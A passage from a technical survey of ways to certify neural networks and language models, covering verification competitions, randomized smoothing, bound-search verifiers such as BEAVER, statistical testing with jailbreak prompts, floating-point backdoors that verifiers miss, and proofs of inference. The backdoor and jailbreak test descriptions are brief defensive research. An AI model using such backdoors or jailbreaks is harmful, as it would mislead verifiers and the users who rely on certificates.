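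*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 25 benchmarks. The competition grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

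High scores on these benchmarks don't mean that verifiers are ready for language models. The vision-transformer benchmark uses models with fewer layers and attention heads because full-size models would have been too difficult. Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

The new specification format in the 2026 competition can describe properties that involve running the same network twice, which the old format couldn't. This matters for stability in particular because a developer can now state directly that two related inputs must get the same answer, without fixing the reference answer beforehand.

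Memory is another obstacle to verifying larger networks, because linear bound propagation has to store large tables of coefficients as well as the model's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split this work between two graphics processors in two ways. One halved peak memory but used plain intervals in parts of the calculation, which loosened the bounds on a six-layer network's outputs by as much as 792. The other reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. These savings help but are too small to close a thousandfold gap.

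*ZonoGPT* (2026), a later paper from the team behind NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, aims to verify large GPT models. A proof for a larger transformer would not by itself solve the problem with embedding regions, because Liu and colleagues' radius describes how far one word's vector can move, and the region may contain no other word.

### Voting over masked copies

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It certifies a model by taking the majority answer over many randomly altered copies of the input. For a 20-word text, one version works as follows:

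1. The system makes many copies of the text. In each one it keeps four words, chosen at random, and hides the other 16.
2. The model classifies every copy.
3. The system gives the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker replaces r of the 20 words. A copy that hides all r of them looks exactly as it would have without the attack, so the model's answer can't change. The attack can affect only copies that show at least one replaced word, and the probability of that is

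1 − C(20 − r, 4) / C(20, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four words from n. In the worst case, every affected copy switches to the same wrong answer. The original answer must therefore lead by enough to keep more than half of the votes.

| Words replaced | Copies that show at least one | Share of votes the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | More than 70% |
| 2 | 37% | More than 87% |
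| 3 | 51% | More than 100% |

This system can certify an answer against up to two replaced words but never three, however good the model is. If it kept two words instead of four, it could certify against up to five replacements, but the model would have to classify the text from those two words alone.

The vote shares are estimates, so the certificate is statistical. If 4,500 of 5,000 copies give the same answer, the true share is at least 89% with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify two replacements. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound is about 84%, which is enough to certify only one replacement.

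Part of this robustness comes from ignoring information. When each copy keeps four of 20 words, "not" and the word it negates appear together in only about 3% of copies. The certificate also covers every replacement, including ones that reverse the meaning. If a 20-word medical question is certified against one replacement, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same when "now allergic" becomes "not allergic". For an accurate classifier, the certified radius should be zero wherever changing one word changes the correct answer.

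*RanMASK*, from 2023, uses this kind of masking. *SAFER*, from 2020, replaces words at random with ones from a pool of similar words, so it can exclude "not" from the permitted changes. Its certificate depends on how much the pools of two synonyms overlap. If the pools of any two permitted synonyms share 90% of their words, the distributions of random copies overlap by 0.9⁶ = 53% after six substitutions, so a certificate is possible, but after seven the overlap is 48% and no certificate is possible. If synonyms had identical pools, any number of substitutions would leave the distribution unchanged, but long chains of synonyms would then force words with distant meanings into the same pool. *Text-CRS*, also from 2023, extends smoothing to reordered, inserted and deleted words.

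Casadio and colleagues report that *SAFER* and *RanMASK* classify 5,000 random copies of each text and *Text-CRS* classifies 20,000, all with transformers of around 100 million parameters. A later method works on a model with billions of parameters. Smoothing can handle much larger models than bound propagation can because it only has to run the model. However, the certificate applies to the slow voting system, not to the model on its own, and it has a small chance of being wrong, between 0.1% and 5% in these studies.

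Masking doesn't work well for insertions, because an extra word shifts the position of every later one. Deleting random words avoids this, since the remaining words close up. *AdaptDel* (2025) is one such method. Suppose the system deletes each word from a copy of the input with probability 0.8. If an attacker has made r edits, the copy loses all the edited words with probability at least 0.8ʳ. That is 51% for three edits and 41% for four, so with this setting a certificate can cover at most three insertions, deletions or replacements. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) also gives certificates in terms of edit distance.

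### Certificates for generative models

*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models by having them label many copies of a text, each made by masking some words at random and replacing them with similar ones. The labels can then be counted as votes. Open-ended responses are harder to count because almost every one is different.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies randomized smoothing to models that write text about images. The method uses an oracle to sort responses into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and then applies the usual theory to those classes. This certifies that the class of the response will stay the same, though its wording may change completely.

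In the standard version of smoothing for images, the system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If a share p of the noisy copies gives the same answer, the certified radius is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.9, the radius is 1.28σ.

An oracle that makes mistakes reduces the radius. If it may misclassify up to 5% of responses, an observed share of 90% guarantees a true share of only 85%, and the radius falls to 1.04σ. Seferis and colleagues' theory therefore requires a known limit on the oracle's error rate.

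Seferis and colleagues show that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies usually reduces the radius only slightly. If 90% of the copies agree and the developer wants 99.9% confidence, the radius is about 1.26σ with 100,000 copies and 1.11σ with 1,000. The saving is important when each copy requires a complete response. If a response takes two seconds, 100,000 of them take more than two days on one machine, and 1,000 take 33 minutes.

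Even 33 minutes is too long for a chatbot, but may be acceptable for checking a few important prompts before release. The radius also describes only image noise or a limited set of word changes, so neither method certifies that a chatbot will give equivalent answers to every paraphrase of a question.

### Testing with paraphrases

The evidence on free paraphrase comes from tests, which show that rewording can affect models' performance, but by varying amounts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) summarises earlier work in which paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered models' scores significantly but left their ranking largely intact. In one earlier study, changes to a prompt's formatting, such as its layout, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though this was the most extreme result and not a typical one.

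More recent models can look quite stable. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse facts they have stored about a user, for instance by bringing them up in an unrelated conversation. It compared failure rates on 50 test cases before and after paraphrasing:

| Model | Failures, original wording | Failures, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 36% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 64% |
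| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 76% |

These totals can hide a lot of instability. Claude failed 18 cases in the original wording and 17 in the paraphrased version. As few as one or as many as 35 of the 50 results could have changed, the latter if all 18 failures became passes and 17 passes became failures. To test the property in this section, evaluators have to compare the two results for each case.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) challenged four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, with arguments intended to make them abandon a position. It tested whether each model made the same choice to hold its position or give way when the challenge was paraphrased in two different ways. For all four models, choices under the original and paraphrased challenges agreed only moderately.

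The number of paraphrases per question also affects the result. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors. It reports the number of questions on which a single paraphrase breaks a correct answer and the number on which at least one of five does. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of breaking the answer, at least one of five would do so on 23% of questions. An attacker can try many more than five. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the paraphrases that caused failures were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't, so a filter for long or convoluted questions would not have caught them.

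A developer can turn such tests into a statistical certificate by sampling questions and paraphrases at random from a fixed source. If 300 sampled questions, each reworded once, produce no changed answers, the rate of change is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the calculation in the opening section. This bound applies only to paraphrases drawn at random from that source. It is weaker than the formula at the start of this section, which fails if even one paraphrase changes the answer.

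## Bounds on the probability of a forbidden output

A word-level robustness certificate covers many versions of one input but only a single output label. A chatbot can give many responses to one fixed prompt, and the more pressing question is often how likely it is to produce something forbidden, such as a private email address or a line of insecure code.

### Why sampling misses rare outputs

The simplest approach is to generate many responses and count the forbidden ones, but this can miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a forbidden response to a certain prompt once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who generates 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of seeing no forbidden response, and can then conclude from the binomial bound only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If a million people send that prompt, about ten will get the forbidden response.

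Counting responses also wastes information. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a whole response. A tester who only counts responses doesn't use these probabilities, and uses compute again each time the model repeats a common response.

### Searching the tree of responses

Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, adds up exact probabilities to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt satisfies the chosen oracle.

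BEAVER arranges the possible responses in a tree. The root is the empty response and each branch adds one token, so every point in the tree is the beginning of a response. The ends of the branches explored so far form the frontier. Each of them is a complete response that satisfies the oracle, a complete response that violates it, or a sequence that is still unresolved. The search runs as follows:

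1. It starts with the empty response, which is unresolved and has a probability of 1.
2. It picks the most probable unresolved sequence.
3. If that sequence is incomplete, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and replaces the sequence with all its one-token extensions.
4. If the sequence is complete, it runs the oracle and records the verdict.
5. It stops when every unresolved sequence has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of model runs.

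Suppose that responses with a total probability of 0.60 have satisfied the oracle, responses with 0.15 have violated it, and 0.25 is unresolved. The probability of a satisfactory response then has a lower bound of 0.60, if all the unresolved responses are violations, and an upper bound of 0.85, if none are. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below a threshold, which they set at 0.9, and safe otherwise. Since the upper bound is below 0.9, this prompt is certified risky even though a quarter of the probability is unresolved. A prompt whose bounds lie on either side of 0.9 remains unclassified.

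The bounds are sound because they account for all of the probability. Extending a sequence divides its probability among the extensions, so the probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1, and every possible response either is on the frontier or continues exactly one unresolved sequence. An oracle verdict moves probability out of the unresolved group and can only tighten the bounds. The user can therefore stop at any time and still have valid bounds. Because a vocabulary can contain 150,000 tokens, in practice the program drops the least likely ones at each step, but it counts their probability as unresolved.

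Wadhwa and colleagues prove that a verifier reaches any given tolerance with the fewest model runs if it always extends the most probable incomplete sequence first. Every verifier of this kind has to extend each incomplete sequence whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

If later tokens can't undo a violation, BEAVER can also stop exploring a branch as soon as the violation appears. In one toy example, a model answers a request to list files by writing shell commands, and the oracle forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. Judging only complete responses takes eight model runs and bounds the probability of an allowed response between 0.58 and 0.91, which doesn't settle whether the prompt is risky. Stopping at the first forbidden command takes three fewer runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83, which is enough to certify the prompt as risky.

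### Results on five models

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. The first task's oracle checks for any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a failed energy company's emails. The second task's oracle applies pattern-matching rules for insecure C and C++ code, and the third task's oracle uses Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two.

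The table gives the number of prompts certified risky, certified safe and left open.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
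| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's result on one task does not reliably predict its result on another. Qwen3-4B had by far the fewest risky prompts for toxic text, but was about average on email addresses and not much better than Gemma on code. Across all five models, 46% of the code prompts remained unresolved, compared with 21% for toxic text and 6% for email addresses.

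Each prompt took about two minutes for code and toxic text, and 3.5 seconds for email addresses. With 32 prompts running at once, a task of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples whole responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same maximum budget, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts for toxic text, 1.2 times as many for code, and practically the same number for email addresses. The sampling verifier needed 13 times as many model runs for email addresses.

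Ordinary statistical testing could also have caught the prompts behind the figure of 7.6. If half of the responses to a prompt are toxic, a tester who draws 20 will typically see about ten toxic ones, which shows with 95% confidence that the rate is above 30%. Those 20 responses take at most 640 model runs, close to BEAVER's average of 538 on this task. BEAVER's advantage in such cases is that its verdict doesn't carry the 5% chance of error.

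The experiments also show little about rare outputs, because a prompt certified safe may still produce a violation up to 10% of the time. A search that reaches a tolerance of 0.001 has checked every response with a probability above 0.001, but the less probable responses can together account for much of the total probability. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds were 0.68 and 0.91, leaving more than a fifth of the probability unresolved.

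### Why danger is easier to certify than safety

For toxic text, BEAVER certified a total of 822 prompts as risky and only two as safe across Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama. Much of this imbalance reflects the models' behavior. Each model gave, on average, at least 61% of its probability to responses that violated the oracle, which is unsurprising because some system prompts included requests for swear words.

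The method also certifies prompts as risky more easily than it certifies them as safe. At a threshold of 0.9, a risky verdict requires confirmed violations that hold just over 10% of the probability, and the search can often stop at the first few offending tokens. A safe verdict requires the search to finish responses that hold 90% of the probability, and harmless responses can be worded in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues found this when they applied BEAVER to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model concluded that it should refuse in 301 samples of reasoning about toxic prompts, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one of them, because each wording of a refusal was too improbable for the search to resolve.

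Longer responses make this much worse. If the most likely token at every step has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 32-token response has a probability of about 0.03, but any response longer than 65 tokens falls below the tolerance of 0.001. The search would never complete a response that long, so the lower bound would stay at zero even for a perfectly harmless model.

Lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of unresolved code prompts for Qwen3-4B from 176 to 99, and most of the newly resolved prompts were certified safe. It also raised the average number of model runs from about 220 to 6,100.

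### Limits on the claim

The main results apply to responses of limited length sampled at temperature 1. BEAVER treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so the guarantee does not cover a dangerous line that would have started after the limit. Sampling settings mainly affect the numbers of safe and open prompts. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the code task on Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, sampling only from the most likely tokens, the number of safe prompts rose from 53 to 189 and the number of open ones fell from 144 to 9, while the number of risky ones hardly changed. An operator who always uses fixed settings can verify the model under those settings directly, with less computation.

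The "deterministic" verdicts are also not fully repeatable. Two identical runs disagreed on three to six of 300 prompts, because the software that ran the model returned slightly different probabilities.

The choice of oracle can affect the results more than that. In an earlier experiment, raising Detoxify's cut-off for toxicity from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. The email oracle counts any listed address as a leak, even if it doesn't belong to the person named in the request, and ignores real addresses that aren't on the list. BEAVER's bounds are sound in all these cases, but they apply to the probabilities of different events.

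### Model checking with a probabilistic logic

Formal methods researchers have long checked systems that behave randomly by modelling them as Markov chains, which move from state to state with fixed probabilities. They state requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds time and probability to ordinary logic. Its operators F and G mean "eventually" and "always". For example, the formula P≤0.01(F leak) requires at most a 1% chance that a leak ever occurs, and P≥0.9(G polite) requires at least a 90% chance that the text stays polite throughout.

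*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this approach to text generation. Each partial text is a state, labelled with a score for a property such as sentiment or gendered language. At each step, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches α or their number reaches k, and assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state. A standard model checker then evaluates the formula on the resulting chain.

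In one experiment, when given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of closely matching the original after five more tokens, compared with 6% for Gemma-2B. The computation needed rises quickly with length. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, the chain had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The longest texts tested had ten tokens.

These probabilities are exact for the shortened chain but not for the model. With α = 0.8, the chain may keep as little as 0.8⁵ = 33% of the probability after five tokens, or less if the limit k applies first. BEAVER would report the rest as unresolved, but this method counts it as not reaching the forbidden state. A result of 3% therefore means that the model's probability is at least 3%, and a result of zero doesn't show that the model is safe. Two of the models scored zero for gendered language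 because they produced no useful text.

The logic can express requirements that can't be stated as a verdict on one complete response, such as a limit on the probability that generation reaches a point where a leak is more likely than not. For a simple ban on certain content, BEAVER's two bounds are more informative.

### A lower bound on harm alone

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree of responses, but look for rare harmful ones. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt and compare the model's average internal activity on the two groups. The difference gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours probable sequences that produce internal activity in that direction. It then adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds.

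If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer responses that violate the oracle, but the lower bound stays valid because it sums their exact probabilities. In one test, a small Llama model received a request for dangerous instructions. A thousand tokens of ordinary sampling produced no harmful response, which gave an upper bound of 5% on the probability of harm. With the same number of tokens, the search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. In another test, it found an unlikely opening token after which the model produced harmful text.

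This bound can prove a model unsafe but never safe, since a true rate of 5% would have been consistent with both results. Most of the tests also used short lists of forbidden words as the oracle, so they would flag a response that mentions one of the words in a warning.

Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On two models, it certified 12 and 13 code prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. For toxic text, it certified 6 and 20 prompts, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The comparison used the 10% threshold, so it doesn't show which method is better at finding the one-in-a-million responses that Nazeri and colleagues designed theirs to find.

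### From one prompt to many

A deployed model receives far more prompts than anyone can verify one by one. A tester can draw prompts at random from a chosen distribution and use the binomial bound to estimate how often the model fails on prompts from that distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such tests. A Lumos program draws a random scenario from a graph, turns it into a prompt, runs the model on it and passes the response to a judge. It repeats this independently a fixed number of times and then computes the bounds.

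Chaudhary and colleagues show that Lumos can express tests that earlier researchers had written as separate scripts. One of them, a test for bias, gives the model two prompts that are identical except that one mentions a male engineer and the other a female one. Both prompts start with the same text, made by randomly mixing extra instructions into a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training). A classifier checks whether the two responses treat the engineers alike. Equal treatment is a hyperproperty because neither response can violate it alone.

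Another test covers conversations of several turns. It uses a graph in which each point is a harmful question and lines connect questions with similar meanings. A program follows a random path through the graph, asking one question per turn, and the model fails if any of its responses is harmful. In a more aggressive version, the program moves to a question closer to its harmful goal when the model complies and further from that goal when the model refuses.

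The methods differ in how much they leave to chance:

| Method | What is random | What is exact | Who chooses the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | Nothing | Both bounds | The tester, one at a time |
| Gross and colleagues | Nothing | The probability in the shortened chain | The tester, one at a time |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Only the examples that guide the search | The lower bound on harm | The tester, one at a time |
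| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | Which 300 prompts are drawn | The verdict on each prompt | The researchers, from requests and jailbreaks |
| Lumos, bias | The added text and the responses | Nothing about the model | The researchers, from one jailbreak and extra instructions |
| Lumos, conversations | The path and the responses | Nothing about the model | The researchers, through the question graph |
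| Lumos, driving | The scene | The model's single answer to each scene | The researchers, through a simulator |
| Lumos, privacy | The added text | The bounds for each prompt | The researchers, from ten requests and a list of instructions |

Because Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random, their counts also give certificates for the larger collections. With 95% confidence, each of the five models is risky on at least 42% of the email prompts. For code prompts, the figure is at least 27% for every model and at least 46% for Llama.

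These figures are minimums, because open prompts count as not risky. Applying the same calculation to the prompts certified safe gives a maximum. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the share of risky prompts is between about 14% and 58%. Most of that range comes from the 104 open prompts, so drawing more prompts would narrow it only a little.

The privacy test in Lumos combines random prompts with an earlier version of BEAVER. Chaudhary and colleagues put 50 random jailbreak texts in front of each of ten requests for an email address and averaged BEAVER's bounds. They report that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private information under adversarial prompts. That average combines three requests for which the certified chance of a leak is at least 79% with seven for which the certificate doesn't establish any leak. The average is also 24% without the jailbreaks, so the test doesn't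 show that they made leaks more likely for this model.

When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one response per prompt, between 94% and 99% of responses were free of leaks. They attribute the difference to the model's default sampling settings. But BEAVER's bounds imply that practically every response to the three worst requests leaks. Settings that only favour likelier responses couldn't prevent that, so the two tests may have differed in some other way.

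For driving, Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that answer questions about images, using 200 simulated road scenes per test. Asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL correctly answered "yes" 78% to 88% of the time in clear weather but only 3% to 10% of the time in heavy rain. They call this a critical safety failure, but in their example the model advised against the turn because of poor visibility, which is overcautious but hardly dangerous. The judge only checks whether the answer matches the expected "yes". The other model, Llava, made a more worrying mistake when it missed a barrier and said there was no need to stop. It answered the braking question correctly only 19% to 30% of the time in clear weather.

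All these certificates depend on the choice of prompt distribution. They don't cover an attacker who searches for the worst prompt, and someone can lower the certified risk without changing the model by adding prompts that are less likely to produce a forbidden output.

The bounds also depend on the judge, though a tester can correct for its average errors. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 10% of all responses, the true rate of harm is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. The tester needs human-labelled examples to estimate the judge's error rates, and those estimates are also uncertain. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a statistical framework for certifying models with imperfect judges. It states that its certificates are relative to the labelled data, so any bias in the human labels carries over into the result.

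## Whether the certificate covers the model that is running

A certificate applies to the model that the verifier or tester examined. Users interact with a service that runs on particular chips with settings the operator can change at any time, so a correct certificate may describe something slightly different from what they are using.

### Sums that depend on their order

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and values as exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add them in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software library and how many requests the server handles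 together.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding made two verifiers unsound. Szász and colleagues later built networks that behave differently depending on where they run. To a classifier for handwritten digits, they added a few weights whose sum depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic and switches a backdoor on or off. On a graphics processor, using the same software library in both cases, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% when given one image at a time.

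All eight verifiers tested on the backdoored networks, including β-CROWN, a component of the leading tool α,β-CROWN, missed the backdoor that responds to numerical precision. They also missed one that responds to a rare order of addition, although none of the environments tested triggered it. Verifying with more digits doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate description of the network computed in exact arithmetic, which nobody runs.

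Bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order varies from run to run, the bounds have to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

The attack requires control of the weights. If nobody has tampered with them, rounding should matter mainly when two answers are almost tied. BEAVER's repeated runs, for example, disagreed on only a few prompts.

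### Changes the operator makes

The running model can also differ from the certified one in larger ways. Compressing a model to use fewer bits per weight can change its behavior. Sampling settings also matter, and BEAVER's main bounds hold only at temperature 1. The operator places the system prompt before every conversation as part of the model's input, so editing it turns every certified prompt into a new one. A provider may also replace the model without changing its name. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones.

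A differential privacy guarantee still holds after all of these changes unless the operator uses the protected data again. Guarantees about the model's answers do not automatically carry over, so anyone relying on them needs evidence that the certified model, with the certified settings, produced the answer they received.

### Running the request again

Someone who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the answers. For an exact match, the operator has to fix the random seed and the order of every sum. Fixing the order also gives a verifier a single sequence of arithmetic to follow. A match shows that the stated weights and settings produce that answer. *TAO* (2025) notes that exact replay across different graphics processors is possible, but runs noticeably slower and takes considerable engineering work.

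*TAO* allows small differences by setting a tolerance for each type of operation, based on mathematical limits on rounding error and errors measured in practice. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute down to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. *TAO* does not detect changes small enough to stay within the tolerances.

### Asking the hardware

Customers of a commercial service usually can't rerun anything, because they don't have the weights. Some services, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, therefore use the same kind of attestation as Google's aggregation servers, and customers can check it before sending a prompt.

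Attested software still has to load the right model and use the right settings. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit of six attested inference systems that found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification could succeed with the wrong model or unchecked generation settings. In others, no evidence showed that the main processor and the graphics processor had worked on the same request. In November 2026, the provider Phala disclosed that an attacker could read customers' requests even though the protected hardware had worked as designed.

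### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trust in the hardware. The server sends a short proof along with the answer, and the client can check it without running the model. But producing the proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of zkLLM, which needs about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

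Their own method checks only a small random sample of the computation:

1. After training, someone publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint that later lets the server reveal any single weight and prove that it hasn't changed.
2. The server answers a query and commits in the same way to the value of every neuron during the computation.
3. The client picks a random path from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
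4. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals its value, its weights and the values that feed into it.
5. The client recomputes each of these neurons and rejects the answer if any of them doesn't match.

Checking isolated neurons works less well. When the server uses a different model, the mismatches tend to appear in late layers, so a randomly chosen neuron in an early layer would often pass.

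For Llama-2-7B, a full zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds, while committing to the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds. However, the sampled proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof, and they reveal some of the model's weights.

They also prove less, because the security theorem covers only a server that honestly runs some other model whose outputs differ substantially from the right one's. It may not cover a lightly compressed copy. The theorem also assumes that the two models' internal values are far apart, which Anchuri and colleagues confirmed in experiments on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier. They also tried three ways of forging the values, and none succeeded on any of the millions of paths they tested.

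A server might make a change that is harder to detect, such as altering a single neuron. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a random path has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing through that neuron, so the client would need about 30,000 paths to have a 95% chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

The method is better suited to catching a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model. Even if each check had a 1% chance of exposing the substitution, the provider would get caught after about 100 checks on average. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies a related approach, sampling layers, to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Both authors work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to deploy the protocol.

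### Testing for a substitute

If the provider offers no proof, an auditor can still test the service from outside, but comparing benchmark scores is a weak test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that compressed models score almost the same as the originals. If the original gets 80% of questions right and the compressed copy 79%, 500 questions are too few to tell them apart, because chance typically moves each score by nearly two points. A provider can also make a substitution harder to detect by using the real model for some requests, or for questions it recognises from benchmarks. And if the provider doesn't disclose its temperature, a low score could be due to a higher temperature rather than a different model.

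*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares distributions of responses. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor might collect 99 responses from the trusted copy and one from the service, score all 100 in the same way, and note where the service's response ranks. If both run the same model with the same settings, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Too many high or low ranks over many prompts point to a different model. The paper tested this method on compressed, jailbroken, fine-tuned and completely replaced models. Like any audit, the test can't prove that no substitution took place.

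### Proofs about the serving software

Some customers care less about which model answers than about what happens to their prompts. Many providers promise "zero data retention", meaning that they keep nothing after responding. Kang lists several failures that came to light in November 2026:

- The security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list.
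- Notion, which makes note-taking software, disclosed that Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract not to.
- The AI developer MiniMax admitted that its security system had saved links from users' prompts and later opened them.

Kang's response is Confine, a project that proves properties of the program inside the protected hardware. Verity, one of its two designs, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, and proves that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model. A language model stores intermediate results in memory as it writes, and if a server reuses that memory carelessly, Alice's medical records could influence Bob's answer. The proof rules this out. Verity also proves that the response goes back through the encrypted channel of the client who asked.

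Bastion, the other design, starts from llama2.c, a small open-source inference engine. It proves that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel. Customers still need attestation to know that the verified program is the one running.

Proving that the serving code is correct provides no evidence about what the weights do. Bastion's proof holds for any weights in the format of Llama-2-7B, including weights with a planted backdoor. Verity's proof also covers the model's computation, but if Qwen3-0.6B invents a drug dose, the verified server will still deliver that answer correctly and privately.

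Ordinary software is becoming much easier to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs that engineers normally run on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs show that each program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes.

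These proofs apply to code compiled for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers use other processors, which need different compiled code, so the proofs don't cover the code they run. The proofs also don't show that the libraries give correct results, so an image decoder that produced the wrong image could still pass.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model of the system. Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such proofs. They were responding to an Anthropic engineer who had asked Claude to formalise one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct.

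Other teams are working on the layers underneath. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports that Amazon has formally verified key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that the start-up SF-Tensor is formalising the low-level language of NVIDIA's graphics processors so that it can prove programs for them correct. SF-Tensor's work could eventually help with language models, which do most of their arithmetic on such processors.

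Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design to protect models from the most capable governments, using formally verified protocols, strict separation between parts of the system, and hardware links that carry data in only one direction. This would make certified weights harder to steal or replace, but the weights themselves could still be unsafe.

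### Checking each answer

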